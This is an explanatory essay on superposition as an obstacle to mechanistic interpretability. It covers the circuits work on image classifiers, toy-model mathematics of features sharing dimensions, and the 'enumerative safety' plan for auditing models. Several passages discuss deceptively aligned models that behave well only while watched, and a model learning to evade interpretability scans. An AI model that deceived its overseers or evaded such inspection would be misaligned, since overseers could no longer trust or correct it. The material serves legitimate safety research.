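# Superposition as the central obstacle to interpretability: the argument of 2022–2023 and what became of it

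## What interpretability had promised by 2022, and where it was stuck

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained neural network by working out what its internal parts compute. Its practitioners compare it to reverse engineering a compiled program to recover source code that a person can read. The 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* distinguishes it from other ways of studying networks by its ambition to specify the whole computation and by how strongly AI safety motivates it.

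In 2022 and 2023, the leading advocates of interpretability research argued that superposition explained why language models had been so hard to interpret. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions, by storing them as overlapping directions. The advocates hoped that undoing superposition would let people check what an AI system was doing internally. Critics doubted both that superposition was the right explanation and that undoing it would make anyone safer. The advocates' explanation and their hope both grew out of earlier work, mostly on image classifiers.

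### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network is a long calculation divided into layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total, often one that turns negative totals into zero. The output is the neuron's activation for that input. Because an automatic training process sets the weights and no engineer chooses them, the finished network needs explaining.

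The activations of a layer with n neurons form a vector (a₁, …, aₙ), which is a point in n-dimensional space. A direction v in that space is a weighted combination of neurons. The sum a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ measures how strongly the activation vector points along v. A single neuron is the simplest direction, with a 1 in that neuron's position and zeros everywhere else.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the presence of a curve in an image, though researchers still dispute the exact definition. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI essay that set the agenda for much later work, defined a feature as a function that gives one number for each input. It also claimed that a network's features correspond to directions, and often to individual neurons. It used "circuit" to mean a set of features and the weights that connect them. In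 a 2021 podcast interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah, the essay's main writer, compared neurons to the variables in a program and weights to its instructions. Someone who knows what the variables store can follow the instructions.

The worked examples in *Zoom In* came from InceptionV1, an image classifier. Several of its neurons respond to curved edges, each at a different angle. To show that these were curve detectors, Olah and colleagues generated images that activated the neurons as strongly as possible, looked through photographs that activated them, tested them on synthetic curves, and rotated the images to see whether the neighbouring detector responded instead. They also examined the weights and found that each detector has strong positive weights, laid out in the shape of the curve, from cruder curve detectors with the same orientation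 in an earlier layer, and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation. Finally, they set the weights by hand, following their own account of the algorithm, and obtained neurons that behaved much like the originals. Few explanations of a neural network have met so high a standard, though this one covers a very small part of the network.

A larger circuit runs across four layers. Two mirrored pathways detect dog heads, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and each pathway inhibits the other. A neuron at the end responds to either orientation. The team could follow the circuit because each neuron in it had one recognisable meaning.

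Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues checked whether it was detecting some subtle resemblance between cats and cars, and found that it responds separately to whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Such neurons make circuits hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider separately.

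*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reported that a neuron in BERT, a language model Google researchers had introduced in 2018, seemed to respond to different things in different datasets. In questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In sentences from Wikipedia, they described historical events or began with a date. In a collection of novels, they were about people handling objects, such as a briefcase, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

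"Polysemantic" describes what a researcher sees when looking at a neuron. Superposition is one proposed reason for it, and there are others.

### What the research was supposed to do for safety

*Zoom In* makes three main scientific claims, which it calls speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights join them into circuits, and similar features and circuits recur across models. It contains no argument about AI safety. The safety case for interpretability had appeared a few months earlier, in the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger's November 2019 post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a human's). Hubinger warned that the post was an interpretation, but Olah commented that it was "a pretty accurate description of my present views".

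Hubinger listed four benefits of interpretability in Olah's order of importance, with auditing first. On this account, interpretability "gives you a mulligan", golfers' slang for a second try at a stroke. Developers would inspect what an AI system had learned before releasing it, and if they found that it had learned a dangerous goal instead of the intended one, they would discard it and train another. OpenAI's team measured its progress with an "auditing game". One researcher secretly altered a network, for instance so that it labelled pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. A second researcher had to find the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes.

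Interpretability had three other potential benefits. Engineers could design systems deliberately instead of by trial and error, and they could train a model on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer. People might also use a model as a "microscope", extracting its knowledge without letting it act, though Olah thought this approach was unlikely to compete with systems that do act.

Hubinger wrote that the promise of a mulligan held as long as the AI was not actively trying to deceive the tools. The main claim in 2019 therefore left out deceptive alignment, the case that most worried many safety researchers. In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well because people are training or watching it, while it pursues other aims.

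Olah expected that people could, in effect, decompile a neural network into code that humans understand, perhaps as long as the whole Linux kernel, by inspecting every neuron if necessary. In the discussion of Hubinger's post, a reader asked how faithful such code would be. Gabriel Goh, a member of the same OpenAI team as Olah, replied that, as a working standard, the interpretable version should be able to replace the original network with no loss of final accuracy.

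In the 2021 interview, Olah ranked the hopes for interpretability from strongest to weakest. At best, people would understand everything inside a very powerful system and could "be really confident that there's nothing unsafe going on". Failing that, they might understand one part of it well enough to tell whether the system was being manipulative at that moment. A weaker hope was that they would catch some problems with some probability, and this second chance would still be worth having. The weakest was that the problems found in successive models would give society a sense of how risky the next might be. Modest versions of the safety claims therefore existed early on, which matters when judging whether the claims later shrank.

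By March 2022 the list of hopes for interpretability had grown. Neel Nanda, then an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, collected 19 of them in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*. They included speeding up other safety research, enabling regulation, building trust between rival developers, and producing evidence that might persuade sceptics. Two involve inspecting a finished model. The third on the list, "auditing", is to check for any misalignment and release the system only if confident that it is safe. The fourth, "auditing for deception", is to check only for deception. Nanda called this "a much lower bar" that researchers might meet by examining random parts of a model and identifying the features and circuits there, and saw it as a fallback in case interpretability proved harder than hoped.

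What Hubinger had set aside as an exception in 2019 became the easier of the two audits in Nanda's list. Nanda reasoned that training gives a model no feedback on how it represents its thoughts, so even a model whose outputs hid its deception might be easy to catch by inspecting its internals. Nanda compared it to a person trying to think deceptively while sophisticated aliens read their mind, with no idea how to avoid being noticed. Others in a small discussion group that Nanda ran had the opposite intuition. They thought a model that knew of the scan might learn to act on stored habits of thought, and think deceptively so rarely that an inspector would see nothing when it acted. A commenter on Nanda's list thought the analogy was backwards, since the inspectors of a very capable AI would be more like five-year-olds than advanced aliens.

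The group nevertheless rated auditing for deception second of the 19, behind only the general boost to safety research, and auditing third. Nanda wrote the post in one to three hours and told readers not to take the quick scores seriously. The post is good evidence of what people in the field hoped for, but it gives little reason to think those hopes were sound.

In the same discussion, Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, questioned whether an audit would be useful even if it worked. If the audit finds nothing wrong, the model would have been fine without it. If it finds a lethal flaw, the developer holds the model back, and some less careful developer releases a similar one. No advance in reading neurons would answer this objection. Shah preferred to use the tools during training to steer models away from deception. Nanda distrusted this approach because training against a tool may teach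 the model to evade it. A year later, Shah added that the comment had understated the value of auditing, since rivals who know that a developer audits its models deeply may feel less pressure to race.

However, nearly everything on Nanda's list depended on such facts. A researcher can examine random parts of a model and recognise a circuit for deception only if those parts are interpretable.

### The trouble with language models

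In 2021 there were reasons to think that larger models would be easier to interpret. Olah had argued, as Hubinger reported, that moderately capable networks are confusing because they lack the capacity to form the concepts they need and use muddled ones instead. He expected stronger models to have clearer concepts, up to about human level, after which the concepts would become alien. InceptionV1 was easier to understand than AlexNet, a weaker predecessor. CLIP, a newer OpenAI model that matched images with captions, had neurons that responded to strikingly abstract concepts. One responded to the colour yellow, the written word "yellow" and the words "lemon" and "banana". In the interview Olah agreed that polysemantic neurons were probably caused in part by the same lack of capacity.

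Language models did not fit this picture well, though they differ from image classifiers in more than capability. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues admitted this most plainly in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Anthropic's first major interpretability paper. The transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, handles text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). It keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. Attention layers, which move information from one token's vector to another's, alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each token's vector separately and contain what are ordinarily called neurons.

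The team made good progress on attention. They studied toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers, and found components that continue a repeated sequence, which they called induction heads. A first-layer component marks each token with the identity of the token before it. A second-layer component then finds an earlier position marked with the current token and copies the token there as its prediction of what comes next. If "Potter" followed "Harry" earlier in the text, the model predicts "Potter" when "Harry" appears again. The mechanism worked even on repeated strings of random tokens, where knowledge of English could not help, and the team saw similar components in large models.

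"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" left out MLP layers partly because the team had had "much less success in understanding" them. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention components interact with them, so less than the remaining third could be understood without them. According to the paper, the clearest way forward would require individually interpretable neurons, and the team had found few. Those few were about 5% of the way through the model, where neurons often respond to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. In deeper layers, the team struggled even to form hypotheses.

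The failure was more telling because there were theoretical reasons to expect success. Elhage and colleagues noted that the activation function of MLP neurons should encourage features to line up with single neurons. An MLP layer also has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so there should have been less need for features to share neurons. But Elhage and colleagues reported only their own team's experience, with no count of interpretable neurons and no test that another laboratory could repeat.

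Bolukbasi and colleagues, at Google Research, passed 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT. For a random sample of neurons, they took the ten sentences in a collection that activated each neuron most, and two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten. Both found one in 80% of the sets, against 14% of sets of ten sentences chosen at random. But the patterns changed from one collection to the next, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. If the researchers had used only one collection, they might have concluded that BERT's neurons were mostly meaningful. This is the "interpretability illusion" of the paper's title, and its practical lesson was that an explanation that fits one body of text may fail on another.

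The illusion is less clearly a case of superposition, which Bolukbasi and colleagues never mention. They traced it to three other sources. First, the four collections occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space, so the extreme points in any direction come from different kinds of text. Second, sentences with related meanings cluster together, so the ten most extreme sentences in one collection tend to resemble each other whatever the direction represents. Third, annotators see patterns that may not be there. The most generous annotator recorded 1.6 patterns per direction, and the strictest recorded 0.56. Bolukbasi and colleagues also found some directions whose meaning held across all four collections, judging by words that grew steadily more or less common along them.

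They also found that random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did, 82% of the time. The "neurons" here were the 768 coordinates of BERT's final output for a sentence, which belong to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues later argued that a transformer's residual stream has no preferred axes, so one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behaviour. If that holds for BERT, there was no reason to expect its output coordinates to line up with concepts. The study is strong evidence against a careless method, but it provides little evidence about the MLP neurons on which Anthropic's team was stuck.

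### Superposition as one difficulty among several

One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars from wheels below and windows above. Olah and colleagues found no comparable car detector in the next layer, where the weights spread the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. They named this superposition in 2020 and suggested that it frees neurons for other work, since later layers can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two do not appear together.

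"Zoom In" (2020) listed superposition as one of three recurring patterns in circuits. Examples of the other two were the rotated copies of curve detectors and the merging of left-facing and right-facing dog heads. The paper called polysemantic neurons "a major challenge for the circuits agenda". The hope was to "unfold" a network into one with pure features, or to train networks that never mixed them. The paper noted that existing research on disentangling representations studied essentially the same problem.

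At the time, researchers worried more about other difficulties than about polysemantic neurons. Daniel Filan, reviewing Hubinger's post after *Zoom In* had appeared, thought the strongest objection was that powerful systems might not be understandable at all, and he did not expect the manual inspection of weights and neurons to scale. Olah agreed in the 2021 interview, where polysemantic neurons came up only in passing, that scale was "the main downside of circuits". The largest circuit that the team had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. Olah proposed exploiting symmetries, which had simplified the curve circuits fiftyfold, studying larger structures as anatomists study tissues, and, if necessary, having a thousand people work on audits.

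The framework paper of December 2021 uses the word superposition to describe the crowding of the residual stream. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the outputs of all those neurons must pass through it. In a follow-up note in February 2023, Olah called the lack of traction on MLP layers the paper's biggest weakness and named superposition as the suspected cause. He added that other researchers had by then proposed competing explanations.

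## Why advocates said networks store more features than they have neurons

Researchers had suspected superposition for years before anyone clearly demonstrated it in a neural network. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), most of them at Anthropic, set out to do so by training very small networks on artificial data. They had chosen the data's features, so they could check exactly what each network stored and how. They then proposed that real networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". On this view, a language model approximates an imaginary larger model in which every feature has its own neuron.

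Advocates argued that a model would need more features than it has neurons because it has so many things to represent. Large language models contain information about even little-known people, presumably more people than the models have neurons, and people are only one kind of thing a model might need to recognise. This argument assumes that each person is a separate feature. That could be true under the working definition Elhage and colleagues offered, in which a feature is a property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They conceded that the definition was slightly circular and did not insist on it.

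A layer with m neurons has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with m. Using these extra directions for features causes interference. If feature i has the direction Wᵢ and the value xᵢ on some input, the layer's activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, and a reading along Wᵢ also picks up part of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. If features are rarely active, they seldom interfere with each other, and the extra features may be worth the occasional error.

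### The toy model

Each input to the toy model is a list of n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), which stand for the features of the imaginary larger network. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A feature is active with probability p = 1 − S. Elhage and colleagues made the features sparse because most real features seem to be rare. For example, most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King, and most positions in an image do not contain a dog's head. They also gave each feature an importance, Iᵢ, because some features help a network with its task much more than others.

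The network squeezes the n features into m hidden numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a grid of weights with m rows and n columns, and its i-th column is the direction Wᵢ. Wᵀ is the same grid turned on its side, so the network reads each feature along the direction in which it wrote it. The bias b adds a constant to each reading. ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. For a single feature, the two steps combine into

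x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ).

The first term is the feature itself, scaled by the squared length of its direction. The sum is the interference from the other features, each weighted by how far its direction overlaps with Wᵢ. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss, which is the squared error weighted by importance:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

For comparison, the team trained the same network without the ReLU. With 20 features of declining importance and five hidden dimensions, this linear version always gave each of the five most important features its own dimension and dropped the other 15. The ReLU version did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became rarer, it began to store more than five. The less important ones shared dimensions first, and when features were rare enough, all of them did.

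The change is easy to see in an even smaller network, with five features and two hidden dimensions. When the features are always active, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and does not store the other three. At 80% sparsity it stores four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues reported, alongside their own results, that researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had independently reproduced the basic findings. There is therefore little doubt about what these small networks do.

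### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, with two equally important features and one hidden dimension, shows why a network benefits from storing both features in that dimension. Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, and when active its value is uniform between 0 and 1. Each feature therefore has mean p/2, mean square p/3 and variance p/3 − p²/4.

One option is to set W = [1, 0], which gives the whole dimension to the first feature and drops the second. The network then restores the first feature perfectly. For the second, the best it can do is use the bias to output the average, p/2, every time. The expected squared error is the variance of the second feature, p/3 − p²/4.

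The other option is to store the features as opposite directions, with W = [1, −1] and no bias. The hidden number is then h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are x′₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and x′₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁). A few inputs show what happens:

| x₁ | x₂ | h | x′₁ | x′₂ | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
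| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The network makes an error only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². Each output is then too low by s, the smaller of the two values, so the total squared error is 2s². If the two values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the average of s² is 1/6, so the expected squared error is p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3.

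Dropping a feature thus adds error roughly proportional to p, while sharing adds error proportional to p². At p = 0.05, dropping adds about 0.016 and sharing about 0.0008, some 19 times less, because both features are active on only one input in 400.

The ReLU makes this possible. When the first feature is 0.8 and the second is 0, the network computes −0.8 for the second, and the ReLU changes this to the correct value, 0. Without the ReLU, the network would make an error like this whenever either feature was active. Shrinking the weights and adding a bias would help, but a linear network could still at best match one that drops a feature.

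Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, worked through the same pair with features that are either on or off. The best linear reading recovers half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. The ReLU reading recovers nearly all of it when the features are very rare. Researchers often look for a feature with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict it. In a case like this, the probe would score poorly on a feature that the network stores well.

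When both features are active, the ReLU cannot recover their values. The inputs (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0) both give h = 0, so no later computation can distinguish them.

### The phase change

Sharing is not always better. In the example, the two arrangements have equal losses at p = 4/7. Above that, the features are active together so often that dropping one is better. As p falls below 4/7, the better arrangement switches from [1, 0] to [1, −1], with no intermediate arrangement. Elhage and colleagues called such an abrupt switch a phase change, using the term loosely for any discontinuous change.

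Importance also matters. Suppose the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I. Dropping the second then gives a loss of I(p/3 − p²/4), while sharing gives a loss of (1 + I)p²/6. At p = 0.5, sharing gives the lower loss only if neither feature is more than one and a half times as important as the other. At p = 0.05, it does so unless one is more than about 37 times as important. The rarer the features are, the more they can differ in importance and still share a dimension.

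Elhage and colleagues tested this by training ten networks at each of many combinations of sparsity and relative importance. They recorded whether each network ignored the second feature, stored it in superposition or gave it the only dimension. The three outcomes fell in separate regions with mostly sharp borders, close to the borders they calculated by comparing the losses of the weights [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, −1]. The sharp borders encouraged them because they suggested that under some conditions a network might have no superposition at all.

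Tom McGrath, then at DeepMind, calculated the exact loss for this case without a bias and found that in one part of the diagram the best weights change gradually, rather than abruptly, from one arrangement to another. McGrath also found a fourth outcome. When both features are important and often active, the network may give them nearly the same weight, about 1/√2 each, and store little more than their sum.

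Researchers at Redwood Research then asked what determines which features share dimensions. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), each feature receives a capacity between 0 and 1, and the capacities cannot add up to more than the number of hidden dimensions. Training should allocate capacity where it reduces the loss most. Very important features therefore get a whole dimension and unimportant ones get none. Those in between share dimensions, with capacity divided so that a little more would reduce the loss equally for each. In the simplified model that the team could solve exactly, sharing reduces the loss only when extreme values of a feature are more common than in a normal distribution, as they are for a feature that is usually zero and occasionally large.

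### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

With more hidden dimensions, features can share in more complicated ways. Elhage and colleagues explained which arrangements to expect by sorting inputs according to how many features are active. When features are rare, most of the avoidable error comes from inputs with exactly one active feature. If that feature has the value 1, its contribution to the loss, added up over the features, is

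Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)².

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The second is the interference between them, and each of its terms is zero when Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ is zero or less. Two directions more than 90 degrees apart have a negative dot product, so on these inputs their interference adds nothing to the second sum.

Three features can fit into two dimensions in the same way. If their directions are 120 degrees apart, each pair has an overlap of −1/2. When one feature is active with value t, its own reading is t and the other two readings are −t/2, which the ReLU sets to zero. As with the opposite pair, the arrangement fails when features are active at the same time. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the hidden vector is zero.

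A pentagon is harder, because neighbouring directions are only 72 degrees apart and have a positive overlap of about 0.31. The network learns a slightly negative bias, which pushes small false readings below zero. The bias also weakens the true reading, so the network learns longer feature directions to compensate.

To measure how much room each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues defined its dimensionality as

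Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. The denominator measures how many features share the direction. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a regular pentagon, the two nearer neighbours each add about 0.095 to the denominator and the two farther ones about 0.655, which gives 1/2.5 = 2/5, or five features in two dimensions.

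The team then trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions. The features' scores, which could fall anywhere between 0 and 1, clustered at a few fractions: 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms (eight points on a sphere, like a cube with one face twisted). Opposite pairs were the main arrangement over a wide range of sparsity. Many of these shapes solve the Thomson problem of how electrons on the surface of a sphere would spread out. The networks tended to combine small shapes at right angles to one another, so that each feature interfered with only a few others.

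Real features differ in importance and are often correlated, which changes the shapes they form. Elhage and colleagues placed five features in a pentagon and made one of them progressively rarer. The pentagon stretched until that feature was about two and a half times rarer than the rest, then collapsed into two opposite pairs as the model dropped the rare feature. Features that tend to occur together ended up at right angles if there was room, side by side if there was less, and merged into one in the tightest cases. Those that never occur together ended up opposite each other, where their interference does no harm.

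Elhage and colleagues thought that parts of this geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and might be peculiar to their model. Later work supports both the result and the suspicion. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) derives an exact formula for the loss when only one feature is active at a time. It finds that with two hidden dimensions, regular polygons are among the points where the slope of the loss is zero, so the polygons are part of the mathematics of this model. But the LessWrong post *alternative models of superposition* describes a variant that fit dozens of features into two dimensions when its loss counted only the errors on active features. The researchers were not confident in this result, which came from about 30 hours of work, but it is plausible because false readings on inactive features limit the crowding in the original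 model, and the variant does not penalise them.

Intermediate cases also occur when all features are equally important. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the original model under this condition and describes a partial phase, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions but not all of them, and a full phase, in which it stores every feature.

### Computing with shared neurons

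The toy model described so far only stores features and reads them back. The MLP layers that Anthropic's researchers had been unable to interpret also compute new features, using neurons. The toy model's hidden layer has no neurons in the usual sense, because it has no ReLU and so, like the residual stream, no preferred axes.

Elhage and colleagues therefore designed a task that a network cannot perform without a ReLU in its hidden layer. Each feature now has a value between −1 and 1 when it is active, and the network must output its absolute value. Two neurons are enough for one feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with one neuron handling positive values and the other negative ones. A network with three features and six neurons learned this solution.

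The main test had 100 features and 40 neurons, enough to handle only 20 features in the standard way. When every feature was always active, each neuron served a single feature. When features were active 10% of the time, a few neurons responded to more than one. At 3%, a few neurons each served many of the less important features, while the rest still served one each. At 0.1%, every neuron was highly polysemantic. In between, many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and several minor ones. A researcher who looked only at the inputs that most activated such a neuron would think it had a single meaning. Much the same Anthropic team had earlier found neurons like this in language models.

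The team traced how part of one network worked. In the simplest kind of sharing, a neuron gives two features equal weights, and each disturbs the other equally. This network instead protects one feature almost completely by letting it disturb the other more. A neuron might give the first feature an input weight of 2 and an output weight of ½, and the second feature an input weight of −½ and an output weight of 2. Each feature comes out at its correct size, because 2 × ½ = 1. But when the first feature has the value 1, the neuron also sends a false signal of 4 to the second feature's output. In the other direction, the false signal is only ¼. Whenever the first feature would disturb the second output, another neuron pushes that output below zero, and the final ReLU turns it into zero.

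The experiment shows that training can produce neurons that compute with several features at once, but not that 40 neurons computed 100 absolute values well. Each feature was a fifth less important than the one before, so the twenty-first counted for about 1% as much as the first, and most of the 100 hardly affected the loss. Elhage and colleagues noted that they could not measure the gain by comparing losses, because changing the sparsity changes the task.

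Later theory suggests that computing features takes more room than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit about features that are either on or off. If only a fixed number are on at once, the layer width needed to store them grows with the logarithm of their number. Adler and Shavit also showed that if a network of fixed depth must be able to compute any chosen list of ANDs, each on only when two given inputs are both on, its width must grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of ANDs. By this measure, m neurons could store exponentially many features but compute fewer than about m² of them. A network that only has to perform one particular task may need less width.

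Whether training finds such solutions is less certain. In 2025 Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. Its loss was lower than if it had handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. The researchers took this as evidence of computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues found in 2026 that the network's design had accidentally mixed the features in the target outputs. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

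*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports a further test on a corrected version of the task. With the usual squared error, the network learned only half of the 100 features. When the loss used the fourth power of the error, which punishes large errors more heavily, it learned all of them about equally well. According to Shi and colleagues, each feature then used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. Squared error was enough to produce superposition in the toy model of storage but not in this task, and language models are trained with neither loss.

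Having fewer neurons than features is therefore weak evidence about how a layer computes. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) argues that, in theoretical models of such layers, several mechanisms are consistent with having far fewer dimensions than features, so counting dimensions cannot show which one a network uses.

### How many features fit

The exponential number of nearly perpendicular directions might suggest that a layer could hold an almost unlimited number of features. Elhage and colleagues found a much lower ceiling in compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that studies how to recover a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero. If at most k of the n numbers are nonzero, recovery requires a number of measurements m that grows at least in proportion to

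k log(n/k).

For fixed k, this allows n to grow exponentially with m. But in the toy model k is not fixed. Each feature is active with probability p, so about pn features are active at once, and adding features adds to the number that are active. Substituting k = pn gives a minimum width proportional to

n × p log(1/p).

For a given p, the number of features that fit can therefore grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. The rarer the features are, the more can fit per dimension. Because the formula leaves out a constant, it gives only the relative size of this limit. The limit is about 22 times higher if features are active 0.1% of the time instead of 5%.

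Elhage and colleagues applied the bound to their model by arguing that a toy network that accurately recovered every sparse input would be a method of compressed sensing. One could run the network, keep its k largest outputs to identify the active features, and solve for their exact values. Any limit on such methods would therefore also apply to the network. The argument assumes that W roughly preserves the lengths of sparse inputs. Trained networks need not do this, since they often drop features altogether.

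The true limit is probably lower, because compressed sensing allows elaborate calculations to recover the features, while the toy network has only one layer of weights and a ReLU. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 result by Garg and colleagues for the simplest reading method, a single linear map that must work for every combination of k active features. The width this method needs grows almost as fast as k squared, whereas the width the best methods need grows only slightly faster than k. If many features are active at once and the next layer must read them linearly, a layer may therefore hold far fewer features than the compressed-sensing bound allows.

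### What the authors expected to carry over

Elhage and colleagues wrote that networks show superposition "in at least some regimes", but that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expected superposition and the mixture of pure and polysemantic neurons to carry over. They were much less sure about the geometry and about the sudden jumps that features made during training from one fraction of a dimension to another.

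They placed a possible link with adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to make a network fail) between these two groups. In the toy model, an attacker can exploit interference by making small changes to many features, which add up to a large change in the reading for one. The networks became more than three times as vulnerable as superposition formed, and their vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. They noted that other explanations of adversarial examples don't involve superposition.

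Their main evidence that the model was realistic was that it matched earlier observations of real networks. Real layers often contain both pure and polysemantic neurons, as the absolute-value networks did. In InceptionV1, the image classifier of the earlier circuits work, polysemantic neurons become more common in later layers. The authors suggested this was because later layers detect rarer things, and rarity favours superposition. In transformers, by contrast, they had found that neurons in the first MLP layer were extremely polysemantic. They suggested that this layer might distinguish very specific cases, such as whether "die" is an English, German or Dutch word, which would also be rare.

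Both explanations are plausible, but they account for opposite patterns by making the same assumption, that the features involved are rare, and nobody had measured how rare they were. The paper closed with a list of open questions, one of which was whether anyone could estimate the sparsity and importance of features in a real model. Another was whether superposition would fade as models grew or larger models would store more features in the same crowded way. The first on the list was whether a statistical test could detect superposition in a network whose features nobody had chosen in advance.

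## The advocates' plan to list every feature and rule out dangerous behaviour

In the section of the toy-models paper titled "The Strategic Picture of Superposition", Elhage and colleagues connected superposition to safety. They wanted to be able to say with confidence that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone, but nobody knew how to show this. They thought the most promising tool would be a complete list of the model's features, which superposition prevented them from making.

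### A claim about every feature

In a February 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah said that safety requires being able to claim that a model will never deliberately do some harmful thing, whatever situation it is in. Testing cannot establish this, because a model that shows no deception across a million prompts might still deceive someone on the next one. In the essay *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Olah added that machine learning normally deals in averages over a known range of inputs, whereas the worry here is about the worst case outside that range.

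Elhage and colleagues proposed to examine the model's parts instead. The possible inputs are practically endless, but a model should have a finite number of features, and whatever it does on any input, it does through those features and the circuits that connect them. With a complete list of features, F, researchers could replace the claim about every input with a claim about every feature:

for every feature f in F, f takes no part in any circuit by which the model deliberately does X.

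The list would also help with "unknown unknowns", the dangers that nobody has thought to test for, because researchers could go through it without knowing what they were looking for. But it would have to be complete. Olah worried about a feature that activates very rarely but makes the model behave quite differently when it does, and a list that left out that feature would support the wrong conclusion.

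In a footnote, Elhage and colleagues said they hoped to show that a model's features for deception take no part in certain circuits, rather than declare the model safe because it had no such features. The circuits that determine what the model tells the user would be obvious candidates. A model that represents the world has to represent its unpleasant parts, and one that can follow the plot of *Othello* needs some representation of deceit. The list of features was therefore only a first step. Researchers would also have to trace what the worrying features connect to and decide which connections amount to deliberate deception, and Olah admitted that it was very unclear how to capture "deliberate".

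Researchers came to call this plan enumerative safety. *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022), an overview by the interpretability team at Conjecture, a London AI company, used the name two months after the toy-models paper. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) also traces the idea to that paper.

Conjecture's team wrote that enumerative safety might let researchers check only random samples of a model, or only its safety-critical parts. Either would take much less work than checking everything but would also prove much less. If one feature in a million is dangerous, a random sample of 10,000 features will miss it 99 times out of 100. Nanda's idea of auditing a model for deception by examining random parts of it therefore works only if deception involves many of the model's parts.

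### Why a complete list would undo superposition

If a network has no superposition and its features line up with its neurons, listing the neurons also lists the features. For other networks, Elhage and colleagues called any method that can enumerate the features a "solution to superposition". They treated this as equivalent to "unfolding" the activations, or turning the m numbers in a layer into the n numbers of the imaginary larger network, one for each feature.

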